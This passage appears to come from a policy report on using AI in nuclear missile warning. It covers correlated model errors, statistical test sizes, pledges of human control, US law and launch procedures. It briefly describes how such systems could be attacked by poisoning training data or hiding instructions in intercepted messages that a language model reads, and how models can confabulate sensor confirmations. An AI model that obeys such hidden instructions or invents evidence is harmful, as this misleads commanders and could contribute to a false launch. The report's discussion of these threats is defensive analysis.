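The detector caught all the absurd inputs. But it flagged many simulated images that the classifiers handled well and passed most of the real images, on which the classifiers did worse. The classifiers mislabelled between 8 and 24 per cent of the real images that the detector passed as familiar. They did worse still on the real images it flagged, so the detector had some value. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

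Inputs that closely resemble a known category are harder to catch. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 pictures of things outside the 1,000 categories of a standard photograph collection. People had originally put each picture in one of those categories, for example labelling a freshwater fish as an electric ray. With detectors set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, the best of 21 standard methods on ordinary classifiers accepted 64.4 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, and no method the researchers tried accepted less than 51 per cent.

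Pictures that have already misled people are unusually hard to sort, so the error rate for a random unfamiliar object would probably be lower. In missile warning, though, the hard cases matter most, because crews easily dismiss an event that looks nothing like a missile. An average score can hide failures on these cases. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that detectors with good overall scores still accepted many unfamiliar images at the strict settings that safety-critical systems need.

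Lee found a related problem with programs that look for changes in a whole stream of data. The programs detected the pandemic's effect on all eight supply-chain tasks but could not show which tasks would fail. In a nuclear crisis, such a program would probably report that the data were unusual, which officers would already know.

### Several models voting

Real models share many of their mistakes, so a majority vote among them reduces errors less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If three models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong only 10.4 per cent of the time. With enough independent models, the error would shrink almost to nothing.

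Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority reduced errors by almost nothing. Models from different families also shared many errors, with an average correlation of about 0.6 in the underlying judgement behind each vote. Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains however many models vote:

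Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here *p* is each model's accuracy, ρ is that correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is about 14 per cent, so an unlimited number of such models would cut a 20 per cent error rate by less than a third.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a simpler formula, *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], to calculate how many independent votes *n* similar models are equivalent to, where *r* is the ordinary correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes, and adding more models never raises the total above two.

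Voting among models can be less accurate than relying on the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority sometimes outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This happened more often with more accurate models, so using better models may not make voting more reliable.

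Disagreement between models is still a useful reason to call a person, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because five language models reading the same report lack the independence of an infrared satellite and a radar. Li and Hai show that if models share errors more on bad cases than on good ones, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. A screen that displayed "five of five models confirm launch" would therefore be seriously misleading.

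### Tying claims to sources

A language model's claims are easier to check if each one points to a record, such as a radar report with its site and time. A simple rule-based program could then check that the record exists and that the numbers match, and delete any claim that fails. This would catch a second sensor report that the model had invented.

Checking a citation confirms that the model copied the record correctly, but the record may be wrong or may not support the claim. The analyst's chatbot in the spring of 2026 could have cited the Chinese ship's real manifest and still misidentified its cargo. At Minab, a citation would have led to a database entry that was years out of date. Two citations can also rely on the same satellite, so the system has to trace each claim to the original sensor, not just to the last document that repeated it.

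This safeguard seems to have less direct evidence behind it than the others. The nearest evidence is the news-summary test, in which even leading models added false information to some summaries. Nobody has shown how far automatic checks would reduce such errors in a warning centre. A strict test could follow Artificial Analysis's benchmark of legal work, in which graders compare each document an AI produces with the source files. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

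### How the software should fit into the warning centre

All of these safeguards let some errors through, so the design of the screens and connections around the software matters a lot. Four rules follow fairly directly from past failures, though engineers have not yet tested them together with warning crews.

Engineers should keep the sensor channels separate until they reach a person. One model would assess the infrared data and another the radar data, on different machines and with different training data, and officers would see both assessments. They could also see a fused estimate, but it should never replace the separate assessments, because fusion can give both channels the same fault. This separation loses some accuracy when the data are noisy.

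The raw data should appear beside the AI's conclusion, in a form that an officer can read in seconds. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had to work out from small displays whether the airliner was climbing. For a missile alarm, the screen might show how the plume's brightness changed over time, which radars were in a position to detect the track, and whether each had detected anything. Even a good display may not be enough, because people may lack the time and autonomy to assess what an AI recommends, as Messmer warns. Software could also ask officers for their own judgement before it shows its conclusion, but this would have a limited effect, since Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered first and still switched fairly often after advice.

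The system should record the source of each claim, including the sensor, the time, the software version and any person or program that changed the wording. The Defense Innovation Unit already asks for something similar. The record should also show whether a probability already accounts for political intelligence, so that a commander does not count a crisis twice.

Finally, the AI should have only an advisory role, with its output going to a screen and no connection to systems that alert forces or transmit orders. This separation has to cover the early steps as well as the launch itself. In June 1980, a false alarm led bomber crews to start their engines and an airborne command post to take off. An adversary might have seen either as preparation for war.

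### How many trials are enough

Browne and Bailey write that a military AI system may need thousands of simulated test cases before its users can have statistical confidence in it. A nuclear warning system would need far more.

Suppose the chance of a false alarm on each trial is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit comes from:

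(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. The last column below shows how long the trials would take if each of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly events counted as a trial.

| Trials without a false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
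| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Nearly 4 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 38 years |

A single false alarm in the first 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. After any software update, the old trials may no longer count, because a retrained model can behave differently on the same data.

The trials must also be independent. Testers can turn 30 simulated scenarios into 3,000 trials by adding different noise to each one 100 times. But if the software handles all versions of a scenario alike, the test amounts to only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10 per cent.

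Testing takes far fewer trials when each sensor channel has its own model. Suppose an infrared model and a radar model each complete 3,000 trials without a false alarm. Each then has a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together less than once in a million trials, with about 90 per cent confidence. Showing that rate for a single fused model at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 million trials instead of 6,000. Testers could check for shared errors by replaying the radar data from 300 occasions when the infrared model was wrong. If the radar model was right every time, it probably shares less than about 1 per cent of the infrared model's errors.

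Simulated trials cannot show that the simulation resembles a real crisis, however many are run. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of their classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The copies all scored between 88 and 97 per cent on new simulated images with added noise. They scored between 11 and 96 per cent on the real images from a steeper angle. There were only 114 of those images, but the spread is far too wide to be chance alone, and the simulated test had not revealed it.

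Without the added noise, the classifiers were right on only 11 to 26 per cent of real images, while random guessing among the ten types would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the amount of noise by trying different levels on real images, so the repair depended on real data. Engineers could do the same for single missiles, using test launches, but they have no recordings of a nuclear attack.

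### Using AI to argue that an alarm is false

Most proposals would use AI to detect attacks. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, suggests using it to look for evidence that an alert is false. He thinks AI can make an already fast system only slightly faster, and that leaders instead need help with the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. An algorithm trained on past false alerts could check a new alert in several ways and provide reasons for restraint even when everyone present believed the attack was real.

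The idea has a sound statistical basis, because nearly all alarms are false. Suppose a checking program finds grounds for doubt in 90 per cent of false alarms and 1 per cent of real attacks. In the earlier crisis example, one infrared alarm meant about a 50 per cent chance of attack. That chance would fall to about 1 per cent if the program found grounds for doubt and rise to about 91 per cent if it found none.

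The danger in that rise is easy to overlook. The 91 per cent is correct only if the program would have detected this kind of false alarm. If its training data did not include that kind, it might find grounds for doubt only 10 per cent of the time. Its silence would then be almost worthless as evidence, and the true chance of attack would still be about 52 per cent, but a commander who had learned to rely on the program would take the silence as confirmation.

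The program could also dismiss a real attack, a risk Sankaran does not discuss. Every nuclear alarm on record was false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would be right in every historical case. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, and the program might learn to recognise signs of simulation instead of signs of an attack. An enemy who knew how the program worked could make a first strike look like a famous false alarm, for example by starting with five missiles when the sun was low behind high cloud.

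The harm from wrongly dismissing a real warning depends on the country. The United States would still have its submarines, so it would risk fairly little by following advice to wait. A state that expected to lose its whole arsenal might refuse to use a program that looks for reasons to doubt a warning, or set it to raise doubts very rarely.

One of Sankaran's examples also shows why it is not enough to ask whether an alert is false. During a NATO exercise in 1983, the American general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising readiness, despite evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The evidence was apparently accurate, so a program that looked for errors in the data would have found none, even though restraint was the right choice.

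The safest version would give officers specific facts to check instead of a verdict. It might report that the sun is in line with the satellite and the supposed launch site, that Norway has announced a rocket for that morning, or that test software is running on the same computer. An officer can check any of these with a glance or a phone call, and a wrong one would waste only seconds. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that AI could give leaders more time by presenting relevant information quickly, and this is probably the most plausible way to do that. Ordinary rule-based software could report many of these facts. A trained model would be more useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had anticipated, but those would also be the hardest to check before the deadline.

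## Laws, commitments and launch procedures

No public law or policy requires a nuclear-armed state to build any of these safeguards into its warning system. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. How much these promises help depends on their wording, because one that covers only the launch order does not address a false warning that reached the president several minutes earlier.

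### What the seven promises cover

The most broadly worded commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, Britain, France and the United States had made nearly the same pledge in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because information reaches the president through satellites, fusion software and briefing officers.

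Most other governments chose narrower terms. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the texts.

| State | Source of the promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Posture review, 2022; report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision |
| Britain | Joint paper and defence AI strategy, 2022 | Informing and executing the decision; political control of the weapons |
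| France | Joint paper, 2022, which France cited again in 2026 | Informing and executing the decision |
| China | Statement with the United States, 2024; white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; control of weapons systems |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement in nuclear matters |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
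| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations; summit declaration, 2024 | Support for human control of decisions on use; the declaration adds "informing" |
| Israel, North Korea | None | Nothing |

These are political statements, and a later government can drop them without breaking any law. Shanahan points out that the first draft of an American declaration on military AI contained the pledge's "informing and executing" language, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. He adds that the 2022 joint paper does not mention AI.

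The American pledge also changed a little in May 2026, when the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2022 pledge called for a person in every critical action, but the new wording applies to the process as a whole, so one officer near the end of the chain might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new pledge as a reaffirmation, and the administration probably meant it as one.

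The best-known commitment, which is also the narrowest, came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses this as "low-hanging fruit", arguing that leaders were never likely to hand that decision to a machine. The criticism seems fair, since even the Soviet Perimeter system, which left the last step to an officer in a bunker, would have met the commitment. The statement still has some value as a rare agreement about AI between two nuclear rivals.

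If a language model generated a false radar confirmation, the commander of NORAD could read it out on the conference call in good faith, the president could order a launch, and the crews could carry it out. The United States would still have fully kept its promise, because people would have informed the president, made the decision and executed it. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have breached any of the seven promises either, because people were in the loop throughout.

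The word "informing" could be more useful if somebody defined it. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise their targets, so it does not fit warning software, which selects no targets. A useful definition would specify what the person has to do. It might require an officer to look at the unfused data from at least one sensor and speak to the site before reporting high confidence. No nuclear-armed state has published such a rule.

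### The United Nations and the treaty conference

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) warns in its preamble that the technical limits of AI "could produce hallucinations" and misleading outputs, which could lead to accidental nuclear use. The resolution demands human control and oversight of NC3 as a whole, including any part that contains AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to tell other governments about them voluntarily.

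The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its record. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against this one, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

The United States and Russia were among the nine countries that voted against the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the US delegation's objection that another resolution, on military AI in general, risked creating a global regime to control the technology centrally. Five months later the United States repeated its own pledge on human control, so it evidently objected less to the principle than to other countries helping define it.

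The other resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. It led to a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes this as the first UN gathering on the subject. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls such exchanges inconclusive.

The NPT's members had a better opportunity that spring, at their periodic conference to review the treaty. Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that proposals for human control of NC3 at first had unusually broad support. According to InDepthNews, Russia alone opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, and the final draft left it out. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that the conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, for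 the third time running. The AI language would therefore have had no formal effect even if it had stayed in the draft.

Russia's opposition is odd, because in its report to the same conference it promised a decisive role for human judgement. The disagreement may be partly about wording. In December 2024 Russia argued against putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. This argument may be convenient, but nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition either.

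A binding agreement would also be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can do the same for software, and a harmless program could be replaced the day after an inspection. No government is likely to let a rival examine its warning software anyway. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026, which leaves no existing inspection system to build on.

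### American law

The United States has gone further than a pledge by writing human control into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets military policy, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action, such as turning a key. This protects the steps after the president has decided, but does not address how the president came to believe that missiles were on the way.

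A bill now before Congress would be stricter about the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

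Some less prominent clauses may matter more for early warning. The draft would require military AI systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record would have helped in 1980, when NORAD could only guess how often its computers had sent out false data. But the committee wrote these rules mainly for weapons and the use of force, and it is unclear whether they would cover software that only reports missiles.

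Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The House approved its own version in July by 219 votes to 206, with a similar programme for reporting AI incidents (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate stalled, partly over the war with Iran. On 3 December its majority leader took a first procedural step towards a package that may include the bill, and the two parties were still negotiating (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). It is not yet known whether the final text will include the nuclear clause.

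### Is there any guidance for AI in NC3?

Besides legal limits, engineers and officers need a way to judge particular pieces of software. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States had no known guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3, and no agreed way to compare AI with other changes that might do the same job. Participants in its workshop knew of no process for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI.

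This has changed only in part, as far as public documents show. The defence act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The Institute for Law & AI counts it among the more important laws on military AI. It includes a framework for assessing AI across the Pentagon and a steering committee on AI's future, but neither is specific to NC3. A general framework could help by requiring each office to record what it tested. However, general tests tend to measure average performance, which can hide failures on rare events.

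AI adoption has moved faster. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a department-wide AI strategy, which parts of the armed forces have since turned into orders. *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026) implements the strategy for Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighter aircraft, and is mandatory there. Strategic Command appears to have published nothing comparable for NC3.

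Strategic Command has nonetheless embraced the department's aims. Kimball quotes a written statement to a House committee from March 2026 in which Admiral Correll, the command's head, cited the department's push for an "AI-first" workforce. Correll wrote that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse vast streams of data. This is a stronger claim than anything he said in August, but he did not say whether the data included missile tracks.

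Secret guidance may exist, and Strategic Command probably has some internal rules. But allies, rivals and most of Congress cannot judge rules they have not seen. Participants in the Federation's meeting thought the age of the American system gave officials time to set terms first, but new missile-warning software went into service seven months after the meeting.

Shanahan proposes that national security leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, a rule that would apply earlier in the process than any of the laws. Such a label on the report about the Chinese cargo ship might have led somebody to open the manifest before aircraft took off. But analysts already use these tools so widely that every report may soon carry the label, and officers will stop noticing it unless it marks the particular claims that came from a model.

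### A proposed framework and its tests

The most concrete proposal for filling the gap is in the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo on risk assessment. It calls for a common framework written by Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that approves trade-offs in the nuclear arsenal, so that the council had members who understood how AI fails.

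The framework would cover three risks. One is confabulation, or hallucination, and testers would measure how prone a model was to it under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data like those it would process in service. Public benchmarks could not replace these tests, because they consist of trivia questions and news articles, and the relevant data may be secret.

The memo does not specify how to design the test. In a warning centre, testers might take 3,000 records of real missile events, blank out the radar entry in each, and ask the model for a summary. Any radar detection reported in a summary would be invented. If there were none, the testers could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the model invents detections in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such summaries. They would then repeat the test with late data, with contradictory data, and with a note that the commander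 already suspects an attack.

The memo also recommends testing operators and software together in conditions close to real use, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure.

The remaining part is security, for which teams of testers would attack the system in every known way, for example by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. Hidden instructions are a particular worry for software that summarises intercepted messages, because an enemy writes the messages.

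The tests are sensible but have gaps. Confabulation is a fault of generative models, so the test for it would not catch a classifier that mistakes sunlight on a cloud for a missile. The memo sets no pass mark and does not call for checking how often the infrared and radar software make the same mistakes at the same time, which the probability calculations suggest matters most. Strategic Command would also help judge systems it wants to use, and its partner would need enough staff to disagree with it. No public record shows that the Pentagon has adopted the framework.

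### Launch procedures that need less trust in a warning

All of these measures try to make warnings more reliable. A government could also reduce the harm that a wrong warning does. A false alarm about missiles becomes evident with time, because half an hour after a supposed launch from Russia, warheads have either exploded or they have not. An explosion is far stronger evidence than any sensor reading or confidence score, and a language model cannot fabricate one.

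But launch on warning forces the decision before that evidence arrives. Retired Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed an alternative called "decide under attack", and Falcone and colleagues developed the case for it with machine-learning errors in mind. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to strike later. The order might cover submarines and land-based missiles while bombers stayed on the ground, to avoid alarming the other side. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If it proved true and the president was dead or out of contact, the order would stand.

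The main objection to waiting is based on deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack if it expects unacceptable retaliation. Missiles in silos deter partly because an attacker cannot count on destroying them before they launch. If the United States made it known that it would wait, the attacker could plan on destroying them, and a first strike would look more attractive, especially to a leader who thought war was coming anyway. The attack might also kill the president or cut communications with the forces before anyone gave a launch order.

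Falcone and colleagues reply that the delayed order deals with the second danger because it would outlive the president. On the first, they cite Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis finding that the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after such a strike than before it, because many Russian silos would by then be empty and not worth hitting. The submarines at sea would survive too. An attacker would therefore gain little from a promise to wait.

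Suppose that, because so many weapons would survive, waiting during a real attack is only a hundredth as bad as launching by mistake. Under the decision rule for launching on warning, a launch on an ordinary day, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack, would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. Two fully independent sensors in the earlier example give 980,100, which is not enough. In a crisis, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, the requirement falls to about 100,000, which two independent sensors would meet. Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms, as they might if one program processed both, would give only about 9,800. On these assumptions, a president could almost never justify firing before the first explosion.

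The reply seems stronger than the objection for the United States. The reply is weaker for a country whose arsenal is small enough that one strike might destroy most of its deterrent while it waited. Such a country would need forces that can survive a strike, such as mobile launchers or submarines at sea, before it could risk waiting. Mobile launchers would help less if, as Chinese researchers fear, American AI became good at finding them.

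Decide under attack also has its own flaw. If the delayed strike goes ahead unless the president cancels it, a false alarm followed by a communications failure would start a nuclear war. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might try to cause this by faking a warning on several systems and then cutting communications links. They think other channels would probably still work, since no warheads would have landed.

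A delayed order may also be easier to give, which could cancel out its benefit. Take 100 serious false alarms, and suppose a president under launch on warning would fire after five of them. Under decide under attack, the same president might order a delayed strike after 50, because it feels reversible. If cancellation fails once in 100 times, the expected number of mistaken strikes falls from five to one every 200 alarms. If it fails once in ten times, the number is five again, and the reform has achieved nothing. (All these figures are invented.)

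It would be safer to reverse the default, so that a delayed strike goes ahead only after detectors confirm nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. Perimeter worked in much the same way and was also meant to let leaders hold their fire. This arrangement would need detectors and communications that still work after an attack has begun, which are hard to build. But a fault in them would usually prevent a launch, whereas a fault in a cancellation system would cause one.

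A president can already refuse to launch on warning, but Falcone and colleagues argue that having the option puts pressure on a president, who would have to answer for not using it. The option also limits the time for checking a warning. Crews have about three minutes to report because of the deadline for launching silo-based missiles, and without that deadline they would have time to telephone the radar sites. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, wants all nuclear-armed states to agree to move away from prompt retaliation. Rivals could not verify that a president's instructions had formally changed to rule out launch on warning. But this also weakens the objection that the change would undermine deterrence, because an attacker could never be sure that the United States would wait.

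Governments can also gain minutes in other ways, such as by keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coasts. The Federation's workshop noted that some of these measures may carry less risk than AI. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) recommends that governments that use AI use it to lengthen deliberation, in warning systems that can still work if the AI fails.

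### Hotlines and launch notices

During an alarm, the quickest source of new information may be the supposed attacker. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, is promoting a newer one called CATALINK, which would connect the leaders of several nuclear-armed states. The institute's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) reports growing support for such tools at the NPT conference. The institute has a stake in that finding, but crisis communication does seem to divide governments less than disarmament does.

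A bare denial over a hotline is weak evidence. An innocent government would deny a launch, and so would a guilty one that wanted to delay the response, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A call helps when it gives the other side something to check, such as the site and planned path of a test rocket. It may help even more by explaining the actions that an alarm sets off. A Soviet commander who noticed American bombers starting their engines in June 1980 could not have known the reason, and a quick explanation might have stopped a second false alarm from growing out of the first. Staff could prepare such messages before a crisis.

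Launch notices serve the same purpose before a launch. Under a 1988 agreement separate from New START, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and give each missile's planned launch and impact areas. A warning crew that has the notice can recognise the launch when it happens. An attacker could in theory disguise a first missile as an announced test, but could not disguise hundreds of missiles launched from many sites.

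Notice of a rocket launch has to reach the people watching the warning screens, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not. Countries that launch rockets could send their notices in a standard electronic form, which warning software could match to tracks automatically. This would need no trained model or AI treaty, and the officers on duty could check the matches against a printed list.
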